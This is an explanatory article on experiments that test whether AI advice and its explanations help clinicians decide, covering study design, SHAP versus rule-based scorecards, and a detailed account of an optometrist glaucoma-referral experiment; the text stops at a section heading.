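# Experiments on AI advice with clinicians: comparing no explanation, feature attributions and rule-based scores

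## What these experiments ask and how they are built

Experiments on AI advice with clinicians test whether doctors, optometrists and other health professionals decide better when a computer model gives them a recommendation, and whether explaining the recommendation helps. In a typical case from eye care, an optometrist opens the record of a patient with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve and can cause blindness without early symptoms. The left of the screen shows the patient's age, eye pressure and medications, a visual field test and a scan of the nerve fibres at the back of the eye. The right shows the model's one-sentence recommendation to refer the patient to a glaucoma specialist within three months. The optometrist can agree, refer less urgently (within three to twelve months) or decide against a referral for now. Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable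 AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, showed 87 optometrists this screen, sometimes without the recommendation, sometimes with the recommendation alone and sometimes with an explanation below it.

*AI advice* is the diagnosis, risk level or recommendation that a model shows the clinician. A *condition* is one version of the support that a clinician receives.

### Three questions and their comparisons

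Whether "explainable AI" helps clinicians sounds like one question. It is really three, and each needs its own comparison:

1. Does AI advice help? Compare decisions made with the advice and decisions in the *unaided condition*, where the clinician works without any.
2. Does explaining the advice add anything? Compare explained advice with the *no-explanation condition*, where the clinician sees the same advice and nothing about how the model reached it.
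3. Does one kind of explanation beat another? Compare two explanations of the same advice.

An experiment that leaves out the no-explanation condition can credit the explanation with what the advice did. A 2026 literature review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when a map of the image regions behind the prediction came with it. Had the researchers tested only the unaided and the fully explained condition, they would have reported a gain of six percentage points from explainable AI. The bare prediction accounts for 5.2 of those points, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. (The neurosurgeons went through the conditions in sequence, so practice may account for some of the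 gain as well.)

Many experiments can answer only one of the questions. In a 2025 study, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, 61 readers from 17 countries judged scans with and without AI. This was a large and careful test of whether the advice helps, but it doesn't show whether explanations do. The review of medical imaging also describes an experiment that compared only explanations, in which 118 people each saw one of three kinds. Counterfactual explanations, which show how the input would have to differ for the model to give a different answer, did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and comparing the three explanations with each other doesn't show whether any of them improves on advice without an explanation.

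Few studies compare different kinds of explanation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies, nearly all from 2019 or later, of which only four explicitly compared several explanation methods.

### The parts of an experiment

The *clinicians* should resemble the people who will use the system. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which advises companies on testing software that marks possible abnormalities in radiology images, warns that a few readers from one clinic may not represent the wider profession.

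The cases are usually records or images of real past patients. Researchers often include more sick patients than a clinic would see, because they would otherwise need a very large number of cases to study a rare disease. However, clinicians who notice that disease is common in the test may look for it harder than they would at work.

The *advice* may come from a working model or from a researcher imitating one, as in a Wizard of Oz study. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded Wizard of Oz studies from their review, arguing that real models and explanation methods have limits that an imitation may not share.

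The *conditions* can differ in the timing of the AI's help as well as in the explanation. Kraft (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight sleep-medicine practitioners to mark arousals in overnight recordings by hand, with help from a black-box model, and with help from a transparent one. Kraft also varied whether the help came from the start or as a check on work already done. Participants were faster with help from the start, and most preferred it. A researcher can therefore attribute a difference between two conditions to the explanation only if the timing is the same in both.

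The *reference standard* is the answer that counts as correct for a case. It may be a biopsy, a laboratory result, a later examination or the judgement of other clinicians, and the FDA asks that those clinicians take no part in the test. In the glaucoma experiment, the standard was whether and when patients later had eye surgery: within three months, within three to twelve months, or not within a year. No such event exists for insulin doses, so a 2026 study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, used the doses that a panel of three endocrinologists recommended. The choice of standard can bias the result. Kraft found that the AI, alone or with a practitioner, did better than unaided experts when judged against the clinical standard used to train the AI, which gives the model an obvious advantage.

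The last element is the *outcome*, the quantity that the researchers compare across conditions. This is usually accuracy, the share of decisions that match the reference standard. Other outcomes include time, confidence, trust and willingness to follow the advice, which don't necessarily change with accuracy.

### The same clinicians or different ones

In a *between-subject design*, each clinician works under one condition, and the researcher compares groups. In a *within-subject design*, every clinician works under every condition, so the researcher can compare each clinician's results across conditions.

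*The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) compares between-subject and within-subject designs using price quotes from six sports-card dealers, who each quoted a price to a man and a woman. A between-subject design would use only the first quote from each dealer. Three of those quotes went to men and three to women, and the women's average was $1.67 higher. With both quotes from every dealer, the gap was $10, and three of the six dealers had quoted women a higher price. The first gap was too small because the men happened to get the more expensive dealers. Clinicians likewise differ in skill, so when groups are small, a chance difference in skill between them can hide the effect of an explanation or look like one.

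A within-subject design needs fewer clinicians than a between-subject design to reach the same precision. Suppose clinicians' accuracy scores have variance σ² in each of two conditions. If each condition has its own group of *n* clinicians, the difference between the group averages has variance 2σ²/*n*. If the same *n* clinicians work under both conditions, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*, where ρ is the correlation between a clinician's two scores. For equal precision, the between-subject design therefore needs 2/(1 − ρ) times as many clinicians. That is twice as many if the scores are uncorrelated, four times if ρ is 0.5, and eight times if ρ is 0.75.

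Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger found similar figures using simulations in *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments*. A between-subject design needed four to eight times as many people as a within-subject design to have an acceptable chance of detecting a real effect. They were studying gift exchange in economics, so the range does not carry over directly to clinicians. If each clinician judges only a few cases per condition, their scores will be noisy and the correlation between conditions will be low, so a between-subject design will need closer to twice as many people.

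Clinicians' time is scarce, so even a factor of two in the number of participants matters. The studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed had 34.5 users on average, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study with cardiovascular professionals, attributes the many evaluations with lay participants or oversimplified tasks to the expense of working with experts. Splitting participants among four conditions makes the shortage worse. If Gomez and colleagues had split their 87 optometrists into four groups, each condition would have had about 22, but their within-subject design gave each condition all 87. Asking an optometrist for five more decisions is also much easier than finding another optometrist.

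Researchers can go further and have every clinician judge every case in every condition. The FDA calls this a fully crossed design and notes that it gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. But clinicians then see the same patient more than once and may remember the answer. In the insulin study, the eight clinicians set each patient's dose three times: unaided, after seeing the AI dose, and after seeing the explanation. The optometrists saw each of their 20 patients only once.

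The within-subject design requires three extra assumptions, according to List. Everyone must stay to the end, the passage of time must not change the results by itself, and the effect of one condition must not persist into the next, a problem called *carryover*. The last assumption is usually the hardest to defend. List's example is an experiment by Uri Gneezy on a car seller who lies about a fault. Among people who read only the version with a $250 repair, 36% called the lie very unfair. Among people who also read a version with a $1,000 repair, only 18% called the $250 lie very unfair, because the more expensive repair had changed how they judged it. Likewise, a clinician who has just worked with a detailed points score may find advice without an explanation less substantial than if they had seen it on its own. A between-subject design avoids carryover.

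### Confounding

Both designs are open to *confounding*, which occurs when two things change together and the researcher cannot tell which produced the result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) divided 101 radiologists into four groups: no AI, a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of possible diagnoses, and a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, 7.2 percentage points ahead of those who saw the plain diagnosis. But the model had produced each format separately, and its plain diagnosis was right in 75% of cases, compared with 80% for the reasoned one. Part of the radiologists' gain may therefore come from more accurate advice rather than from seeing the reasoning.

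Spitzer and colleagues checked whether differences in the model's accuracy between formats explained the advantage of step-by-step reasoning. The advantage remained after they adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this filter also discards the cases in which the support made the most difference. It is much easier to prevent such differences beforehand by choosing cases on which the advice is the same in every AI condition.

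### Explained afterwards or readable from the start

The risk of confounding is greatest when an experiment compares explanations for different kinds of model. Many accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are *black boxes*, meaning that no clinician could follow their inner workings. For these, developers add a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the model has given its answer. The most common kind in healthcare is *feature attribution*, which shows how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction.

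The alternative is a model that people can understand without a separate explanation. A *rule-based score* adds fixed points for each finding, and the total determines the advice. Physicians have long used such scores, which they can calculate by hand.

Researchers disagree about whether to prefer readable models or post-hoc explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial for clinical researchers, recommends readable models as the first choice where the stakes are high, because a post-hoc explanation may not reliably reflect what the model did. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) adds that even a stable, high-quality post-hoc explanation is not necessarily clinically useful. But simple models can miss complicated relationships in the data. The tutorial concedes this, as does *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*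 (2025), which otherwise favours models that are interpretable by design. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) grants that these explanations do not solve the black-box problem, but argues that they can still improve clinicians' working understanding of a system, make clinician and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

Much of this dispute depends on what clinicians do with an explanation, which an experiment can test. The experiment has to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the model behind it. In the glaucoma project, the black-box model was right about 77% of patients in a separate test set and the points score was right about 71%, so Gomez and colleagues used only cases on which the two models gave identical predictions.

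### How common these designs are

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest count. This scoping review, which maps the field without pooling results into one estimate, covers 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 88 concerned the interpretation of diagnostic material, and 67 of the 88 compared clinicians working alone with clinicians working with AI. Forty-two of those 67 used multi-reader or within-subject designs in which clinicians judged cases with and without AI. Thirty-six of the 67 reported the accuracy of the AI alone, which readers need in order to tell whether clinicians improved on the model or made its answers worse.

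About 86% of the 140 studies reported results in favour of combining clinicians and AI. Strong and colleagues caution against reading this as a measure of benefit, since the outcomes ranged from accuracy to user acceptance, few studies followed patients beyond the decision, and the literature probably over-represents positive results. The figure also mainly concerns whether AI helps at all, and the findings on explanations and displays of uncertainty are more mixed. Of the 53 studies that included these, 38 reported that they made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate, while 22 found that the format mattered and that some formats added mental effort or led clinicians to think the AI was more certain than it was. Because these counts total 60, at least seven studies reported both.

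## What the clinician sees in each condition

In two of the four conditions of the glaucoma experiment, optometrists saw an explanation below the AI advice. They saw a list of three risk factors in one condition and a scorecard in the other. The list and the scorecard are calculated with different mathematical methods, and Gomez and colleagues also presented them very differently.

### The Shapley value

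The list came from SHAP, a feature attribution method that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the formula with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. The extra profit an employee brings depends on who is already there, so the employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of that extra profit over all possible groups of colleagues.

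In a prediction model, the features take the place of the employees and the prediction takes the place of the profit. Let *d* be the number of features and *v*(*S*) the model's output when it has only the features in the set *S*. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is what the feature adds to *S*. The first is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

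Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of glaucoma surgery from three findings: patchy visual field loss (a high pattern standard deviation, or PSD), a thin retinal nerve fibre layer (RNFL), and low overall sensitivity to light (a low mean deviation, or MD).

| Findings the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| PSD | 22% |
| RNFL | 16% |
| MD | 13% |
| PSD and RNFL | 40% |
| PSD and MD | 25% |
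| RNFL and MD | 19% |
| All three | 49% |

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when *S* is empty or has two members and 1/6 when it has one. The value for PSD is therefore

(22 − 10)/3 + (40 − 16)/6 + (25 − 13)/6 + (49 − 19)/3 = 4 + 4 + 2 + 10 = 20 percentage points.

The same calculation gives 14 points for RNFL and 5 for MD. The three contributions and the starting value of 10% add up to 49%, the model's prediction. PSD adds 12 points on its own but 30 when the model already has the other two findings, because in this model patchy field loss matters more when the nerve fibre layer is thin. SHAP divides that joint effect between PSD and RNFL, so the clinician sees two separate numbers that don't show the interaction.

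Lundberg and Lee proved that, once *v* is fixed, only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions. The credit assigned to the features must add up to the prediction. A missing feature must get no credit. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit must not fall. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof does not determine the choice of *v*, which affects how much credit each feature gets.

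### The baseline

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software has to substitute a value. It can use the value from one reference patient, draw values at random from a set of patients, or draw only from patients who resemble the current one on the known features.

Chen and colleagues show how much a single reference can affect feature attributions. Their example is a simple model that uses height, weight and gender, with a reference person whose features are all zero. Being male contributes nothing to a man's prediction if the data code men as 0, but contributes −10 if the data code men as 1, even though the model, the man and the prediction are the same. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites Google's guidance to use a single reference only where it is informative.

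Averaging over many patients avoids the arbitrary zero but raises a problem with correlated features. If the software draws only from similar patients, it divides importance among features that are correlated. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index, yet this method gave it high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Measures of glaucoma damage also tend to worsen together, so the top three features on an optometrist's list could depend on which method the developer chose.

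The baseline also determines who the patient is compared with. If the reference group is older men, SHAP shows why one older man's risk differs from that of other older men. The optometrists could not tell from their list whether a patient's PSD was high compared with healthy people or with people who have glaucoma, because the list showed no baseline.

### Three names without sizes

In the published example, the display lists "High PSD", "Low Average RNFL Thickness" and "Low MD" as the top three risk factors behind the advice. Gomez and colleagues left out the size of each contribution to keep the display simple.

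This removes most of what SHAP calculates. In the invented example, the contributions were 20, 14 and 5 points, but contributions of 14, 13 and 12 would produce the same list. An optometrist who distrusts one of the findings, perhaps because the patient was tired during the visual field test, therefore can't tell how much the advice depends on it. The list also omits the starting value, every feature after the third, and any finding that counted against the prediction. The glaucoma model also used features that a neural network had extracted from pictures of the field test and the nerve scan, and a list of three clinical measurements doesn't show how much those pictures contributed.

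The experiment therefore tested a much reduced version of SHAP. A full chart with signed bars might do better or worse.

### From binned findings to points

Scorecards come from consumer lending, where banks use them to predict who will default. Gomez and colleagues built theirs with scorecardpy's free software package, *Credit Risk Scorecard*. Mamidi, Tran-Nguyen and colleagues used the same package on the records of 7,262 patients in *Development of An Individualized Risk Prediction Model for COVID-19* (2021). *Risk score models for urinary tract infection hospitalization* (Alizadeh, Vahdat and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas. The method has four steps.

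1. **Binning.** The software divides each measurement into ranges, or bins. Missing values can have a bin of their own.
2. **Weight of evidence.** Each bin gets the value ln(share of patients with the outcome who fall in the bin ÷ share of patients without it who do). If 40% of patients who had surgery and 10% of those who did not are in the thinnest RNFL bin, its weight of evidence is ln 4, or about 1.39. A bin that is equally common in both groups gets zero.
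3. **Logistic regression.** The model predicts the logarithm of the odds of surgery as β₀ + β₁WoE₁ + β₂WoE₂ and so on, with one coefficient for each measurement.
4. **Scaling.** The developer chooses how many points should correspond to a doubling of the odds. If that number is Δ, then *B* = Δ/ln 2 and the score is *A* − *B* × ln(odds), where *A* sets the overall level. Each bin is worth −*B* × β × WoE points, rounded to a whole number.

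If a 50-point change corresponds to a doubling of the odds, *B* is about 72. If the coefficient for RNFL were 0.5, the thinnest bin would take 72 × 0.5 × 1.39, or about 50, points off the patient's score.

With the minus sign, a low score means high risk, as on the optometrists' card and on a card for a complication of lupus in *Early identification of macrophage activation syndrome secondary to systemic lupus erythematosus*. Alizadeh and colleagues use a plus sign, so their high scores mean high risk. The choice does not affect the predictions, but clinicians used to scores that rise with risk may need a moment to adjust.

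In the published glaucoma example, every patient starts from 470 points and this patient's findings subtract five amounts:

470 − 9 − 55 − 19 − 28 − 17 = 342

A score below 395 means referral to a specialist within three months. Scores from 395 to 500 mean referral within three to twelve months, and scores from 500 to 680 mean no referral for now. Gomez and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the most accurate predictions in a validation set. This patient's score of 342 is in the urgent range.

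An optometrist can use this display to work out which finding makes the referral urgent, then go back and check it. Without the 55-point deduction, the score would be 397, two points above the cut-off, and the advice would change to referral within three to twelve months. Removing any one of the other four deductions would leave the patient in the urgent range. The optometrist could not work this out from the list of three names.

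The points also correspond to a probability, though the card can be used without it. Gomez and colleagues do not report their scaling. In the original version of the package, which Xie documents in the manual for *Credit Risk Scorecard*, the defaults are 600 points at odds of 1 to 19 and 50 points to double the odds. If the glaucoma card used these defaults, a score of 342 would mean a risk of about 65%, and the cut-off of 395 a risk of about 47%.

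### What else differs between the displays

The list and the scorecard differ in much more than the type of explanation:

| | List of three factors | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the advice | Deep neural network | Logistic regression on binned findings |
| Findings shown | Three | All that count towards the score |
| Size of each contribution | Not shown | Shown in points |
| Form | Three short lines of text | Points table, sum and coloured scale |
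| Distance to the nearest cut-off | Not shown | Shown |
| Familiarity | Less familiar to most clinicians | Resembles scores already used in medicine |

Gomez and colleagues discuss some of these differences, suggesting that the extra text and graphics took time to read and that familiarity with scorecards may have made participants more willing to use this one. One participant praised "having all of the factors listed together" and the scale that showed where the patient fell. Neither feature requires a rule-based model. The neural network also produced a probability, which the researchers divided into the same three categories, so they could have drawn a similar scale for it.

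A few extra conditions would separate these influences:

- *The neural network's advice with its predicted risk on a scale, and no explanation.* Comparing this with the bare advice would isolate the effect of seeing how close the patient is to a cut-off.
- *A full SHAP chart with signed sizes.* Comparing it with the three names would show whether the missing detail matters.
- *The scorecard's three largest deductions, as names only.* This would look just like the SHAP list, so a difference between them could not come from the layout.
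- *The scorecard redrawn as a SHAP chart.* For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value is simply *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − average *x*ᵢ), where *w*ᵢ is the feature's weight. On a scorecard, this is the patient's points for a finding minus the average points for that finding. If the average deduction were 15 points, a deduction of 55 would become a bar of 40. Clinicians would see the same model in two forms.

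Familiarity is harder to isolate, but researchers could train every participant on both displays beforehand or pick a clinical task with no existing points score. Adding all four extra conditions to the glaucoma experiment, at five cases each, would double each optometrist's work from 20 cases to 40.

### Experiments that varied content and format

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate what an explanation contains from how it looks. They used QCancer, a regression model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and two kinds of feature attribution, SHAP and occlusion. Occlusion sets one feature to its baseline value, keeps the others fixed, and reports how much the prediction changes.

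Occlusion is easier to describe than SHAP, but its contributions do not sum to the difference between the patient's risk and the starting value. In the invented glaucoma example, removing PSD from the full set lowers the risk by 30 points, removing RNFL lowers it by 24, and removing MD lowers it by 9. These total 63 points, although the patient's risk is only 39 points above the starting value. The same thing happened with QCancer for a fictitious 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, difficulty swallowing and loss of appetite, whose estimated risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer was 31.9%. The baseline was a healthy 40-year-old woman. Occlusion attributed 30.8 points of the risk to difficulty swallowing and 28.7 to age, and the six displayed contributions totalled about 108 points.

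The researchers presented SHAP as a bar chart and occlusion as either a bar chart or a list of sentences. They tested 94 members of the public and, separately, 69 medical students. Each participant saw the SHAP chart and one occlusion format, both for the same two types of patient, one low-risk and one high-risk. They rated their understanding and trust from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher the occlusion explanations scored than the SHAP chart, with statistically significant differences in bold.

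| Compared with the SHAP chart | Understanding, public | Understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion chart | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.39 | **0.57** |
| Occlusion text | **0.80** | **0.67** | **0.46** | 0.23 |

Rago and colleagues concluded that format is often the critical factor, because only the text version of occlusion was significantly easier to understand than the SHAP chart. When they combined the two occlusion formats, occlusion scored higher than SHAP on both ratings in both groups, which alone would have suggested that people prefer occlusion's simpler content.

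That conclusion fits the public better than the students. Members of the public rated occlusion text 1.06 points easier to understand than the occlusion chart, a significant difference. The students, who are closer to clinicians, rated the two formats almost equally, and the occlusion chart's advantage over the SHAP chart was nearly as large as the text's. With only 69 students, a real preference for the simpler content could easily have failed to reach significance. The researchers also left out a text version of SHAP because they saw no way to put SHAP into readable sentences without misrepresenting it, so the advantage of occlusion text over the SHAP chart could reflect content, format or both.

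Participants also had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. Only the medical students looking at occlusion reliably beat the 25% expected from guessing, with about 39% correct. Yet participants' average ratings of their own understanding ranged from 5.5 to 6.8 out of 10 across the groups and formats. Many people seem to have felt that they understood numbers whose meaning they could not identify, so such ratings are weak evidence that an explanation has worked. Participants made no medical decisions, and every condition included an explanation.

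### What clinicians prefer

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from fields including general practice, surgery, oncology and radiology. They showed each clinician three explanations of a prediction about an intensive-care patient: a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual, and a set of weighted rules. A typical rule predicted survival if X1 was below 8 and X2 was above 2. The model compared the total weight for each outcome among the rules that fit the patient. Two rules with a combined weight of 1.3 predicted survival and one with a weight of 0.7 predicted death, so the model predicted survival.

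Most of the clinicians preferred the bar chart because they could take it in at a glance. Some distrusted it because it was so simple, and one found such a simple account of a complex decision "not believable". Two of the ten who discussed the explanations said they already knew this kind of chart, which may have biased them towards it. The rules reminded clinicians of their own reasoning and gave them a sense of control, but two worried that a long set of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot. About half of the interviewees asked, without prompting, for background on the model, such as the data behind it and how its developers had validated it.

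By contrast, just over half of the optometrists preferred the scorecard. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the displays differed. Röber and colleagues named their features X1 to X5 so that medical knowledge would not influence the answers, but this also prevented participants from checking a rule against experience. Their rules had no running total or scale with cut-offs, and their SHAP chart showed the size of each feature's contribution, which the optometrists' list did not. "Rule-based" and "feature attribution" each cover a range of displays that clinicians may like or dislike for unrelated reasons. The interviews were also exploratory. They lasted about half an hour, and people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to accept the invitation.

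Clinicians in the interviews generally favoured visual explanations, whereas the public in the QCancer experiment found text easier. Rago and colleagues cite earlier work by Szymanski and colleagues that may help explain the difference. In that work, lay users preferred visual explanations but often misread them.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions, and that adding explanations to them is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm. Lundberg and Lee, who developed SHAP to explain black boxes, accept part of the premise. They write that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," but that an explanation of a complex model has to be a simpler approximation. SHAP values add up exactly to the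 prediction, but many different models could produce the same values for one patient.

A scorecard avoids this problem because the sum on the screen is the calculation that produced the advice. If someone has entered the wrong eye pressure, the clinician can correct it and work out the new score by hand.

Rudin also disputes the common objection that readable models are less accurate. The glaucoma models show why overall accuracy can be misleading. The neural network was right more often, but in the separate test set it identified only 35% of the patients who had surgery within three months, while the scorecard identified 69%. The scorecard may therefore be the better model for finding urgent cases, although it also flagged more patients for referral who did not have surgery within a year.

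*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises a different objection, that a readable model helps people understand the machine's decision but does little to help them make their own. The model offers no alternatives to its recommendation, gives no evidence for or against other options, and leaves the decision maker to work out the trade-offs. The glaucoma card shows why a patient scored 342, but it does not help an optometrist weigh the harm of a late referral against the drawbacks of an unnecessary one.

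Some evidence supports this objection. Rago and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Pálfi and colleagues, in which British general practitioners used QCancer with a chart of how heavily the model weighted each of the patient's features. Because QCancer is a regression model, the chart showed the model's own weights. It did not increase the doctors' trust in the model or make them more likely to follow it. But trust and uptake don't show whether the doctors became more accurate, and a chart of relative weights is harder to use than points that add up to a total. The optometrists had a full scorecard and rated it more helpful than advice alone, but they were not significantly more accurate with it.

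## The optometrist experiment that compared all the conditions

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University led the glaucoma experiment and posted their results as a preprint on 24 May 2024. The experiment had four conditions, so they could address all three questions about AI advice and its explanation.

The experiment grew out of earlier work on predicting glaucoma surgery. In *Deep learning-based identification of eyes at risk for glaucoma surgery*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2024) built and tested neural networks with the records of 4,898 eyes from the Wilmer Eye Institute at Johns Hopkins. The networks used data from a single visit to estimate whether an eye would have surgery within a given period. The most accurate network predicted surgery in the first three months. For a random pair of eyes, one that had surgery in that time and one that didn't, it ranked the surgical eye as higher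 risk 92% of the time. Wang and colleagues hoped that such predictions would help optometrists and general ophthalmologists decide which patients to refer quickly to a specialist, and they planned a study with clinicians who make these referrals. Five of the eight researchers later worked on the optometrist experiment.

### Recruitment and screening

Gomez and colleagues advertised the survey through the American Academy of Optometry and their own institution's mailing lists. Participation was voluntary, and everyone who finished entered a lottery for ten $100 gift cards, regardless of their accuracy.

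The researchers required participants to answer a multiple-choice question correctly within three attempts, to keep out people pretending to be optometrists. This is a weak barrier, because if the question had four options, someone guessing without repeating an answer would pass three times in four. The researchers also removed anyone whose median response time was under five seconds and anyone who gave the same recommendation for every patient. They report that 87 optometrists took part, but not how many people these rules removed.

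The participants had a median age of 35 and a median of nine years' experience. Forty-five had completed an optometry residency, and 75 described themselves as moderately or extremely familiar with AI. Optometrists who volunteer for a study of AI may well be more interested in it than their colleagues, so this level of familiarity may not be typical of the profession.

### The task

Each optometrist judged the same 20 patients, five under each condition. The unaided condition always came first, and the three AI conditions followed in random order. The order of the patients and the explanations that went with them also varied at random.

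For each patient, the optometrist chose one of the three referral options and rated their confidence. In the AI conditions, they also rated their trust in the recommendation and how much they had used it. After each set of five patients, they answered questions about effort and frustration. If they had seen advice in that set, they also answered questions about how helpful it was and whether they would use such a system in future. The whole session took 15 to 20 minutes on average.

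In each AI condition, the advice was right for four patients and wrong for one. The researchers set this accuracy of 0.80 through their choice of cases. The wrong advice was off by two categories. It either recommended an urgent referral for a patient who had no surgery within a year, or advised against referring a patient who had surgery within three months. About 30% of the errors were of the second kind, which is more dangerous.

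Eleven of the 20 patients had no surgery within a year, so an optometrist who never referred anyone would have been right 55% of the time. The researchers would have excluded that optometrist for giving the same answer throughout.

### Results

The 87 optometrists made 435 decisions in each condition. An optometrist *over-calls* urgency by choosing an earlier referral than the patient's subsequent surgery warranted, and *under-calls* it by choosing a later referral or none. Each rate covers only the patients for whom that error was possible. The distance from the advice is 0 if the optometrist agreed with it, 1 if they chose a neighbouring category and 2 if they chose the opposite extreme. Ratings run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

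| Measure | Unaided | No explanation | Feature attribution | Rule-based score | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | Each AI condition above unaided |
| Median time per patient | 35 s | 28 s | 33 s | 33 s | No explanation faster than all others |
| Agreement with advice | – | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 | None |
| Agreement with wrong advice | – | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.85 | Feature attribution above no explanation |
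| Distance from advice | – | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.22 | No explanation above both explanations |
| Over-called urgency | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Score below unaided |
| Under-called urgency | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | None |
| Challenge or frustration | 2.61 | 2.38 | 2.46 | 2.38 | No explanation and score below unaided |
| Own use of the advice | – | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.83 | Score above both others |
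| Helpfulness | – | 3.13 | 3.20 | 3.34 | Score above no explanation |
| Willingness to use in practice | – | 3.01 | 3.09 | 3.28 | Score above no explanation |
| Preferred condition | 12.7% | 2.3% | 31% | 54% | No test reported |

Gomez and colleagues called a difference significant if its *p*-value was below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise less than one time in 20 if the conditions were equal. Comparing many pairs of conditions makes false positives more likely, so they applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

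Optometrists were more accurate with each of the three kinds of AI advice than without AI (*p* = 0.005 for bare advice, 0.001 for the feature list and below 0.001 for the score), though practice may account for some of the gain because the unaided patients always came first. The three AI conditions did not differ significantly from one another. Accuracy was 0.04 higher with the score than with bare advice, or one more correct decision for every five optometrists.

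Even the overall effect was slight. The researchers used a Friedman test, which ranks each participant's results across the conditions and checks whether some conditions consistently rank higher. Its effect size, Kendall's *W*, runs from 0, where there is no consistent order, to 1, where every participant has the same order. For accuracy, *W* was 0.09, just under the 0.1 at which the researchers' scale begins to call an effect small.

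The preprint's title, which begins "Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals", is easy to misread. AI advice improved referrals, but the experiment found no significant further gain from explaining it. The researchers acknowledge in their discussion that their findings challenge the common assumption that explanations markedly improve clinicians' performance. They suggest that the explanations may not have helped participants recognise wrong recommendations.

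An optometrist who always followed the advice would have scored 0.80. The optometrists averaged 0.60 across the AI conditions, so they lost more by rejecting correct advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice. Without advice, they scored slightly below the 0.55 they would have scored by never referring anyone. That comparison is partly unfair to them, because never referring anyone would miss every patient who needed surgery.

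Advice without an explanation also saved time, reducing the median from 35 seconds per patient to 28. With either type of explanation, the median was 33 seconds, which was not significantly different from working unaided.

#### Following wrong advice

The optometrists agreed with wrong AI recommendations most often when the feature list accompanied them. Each optometrist saw one wrong recommendation per AI condition, so the averages can be converted to counts. Of the 87 optometrists, 67 agreed with the wrong recommendation when it came without an explanation, 74 when it came with the score and 80 when it came with the feature list. Only the difference between the feature list and no explanation was significant (*p* = 0.02).

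That difference amounts to 13 optometrists, each judging one patient per condition. Gomez and colleagues advise caution because the effect was small and each condition had only one wrong recommendation. Agreeing with wrong advice also doesn't prove that an optometrist was misled by it, because some would have made the same mistake unaided.

Optometrists also stayed closer to the advice in general when it came with an explanation. The difference in agreement was not quite significant (*p* = 0.053), but the difference in distance from the advice was (*p* = 0.008). Most optometrists who departed from the advice moved by only one category, so the two measures give nearly the same result and are not independent findings. The researchers suggest that explanations may have strengthened *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. They also point out that staying close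 to advice that is usually right can improve decisions.

#### Unnecessary and missed referrals

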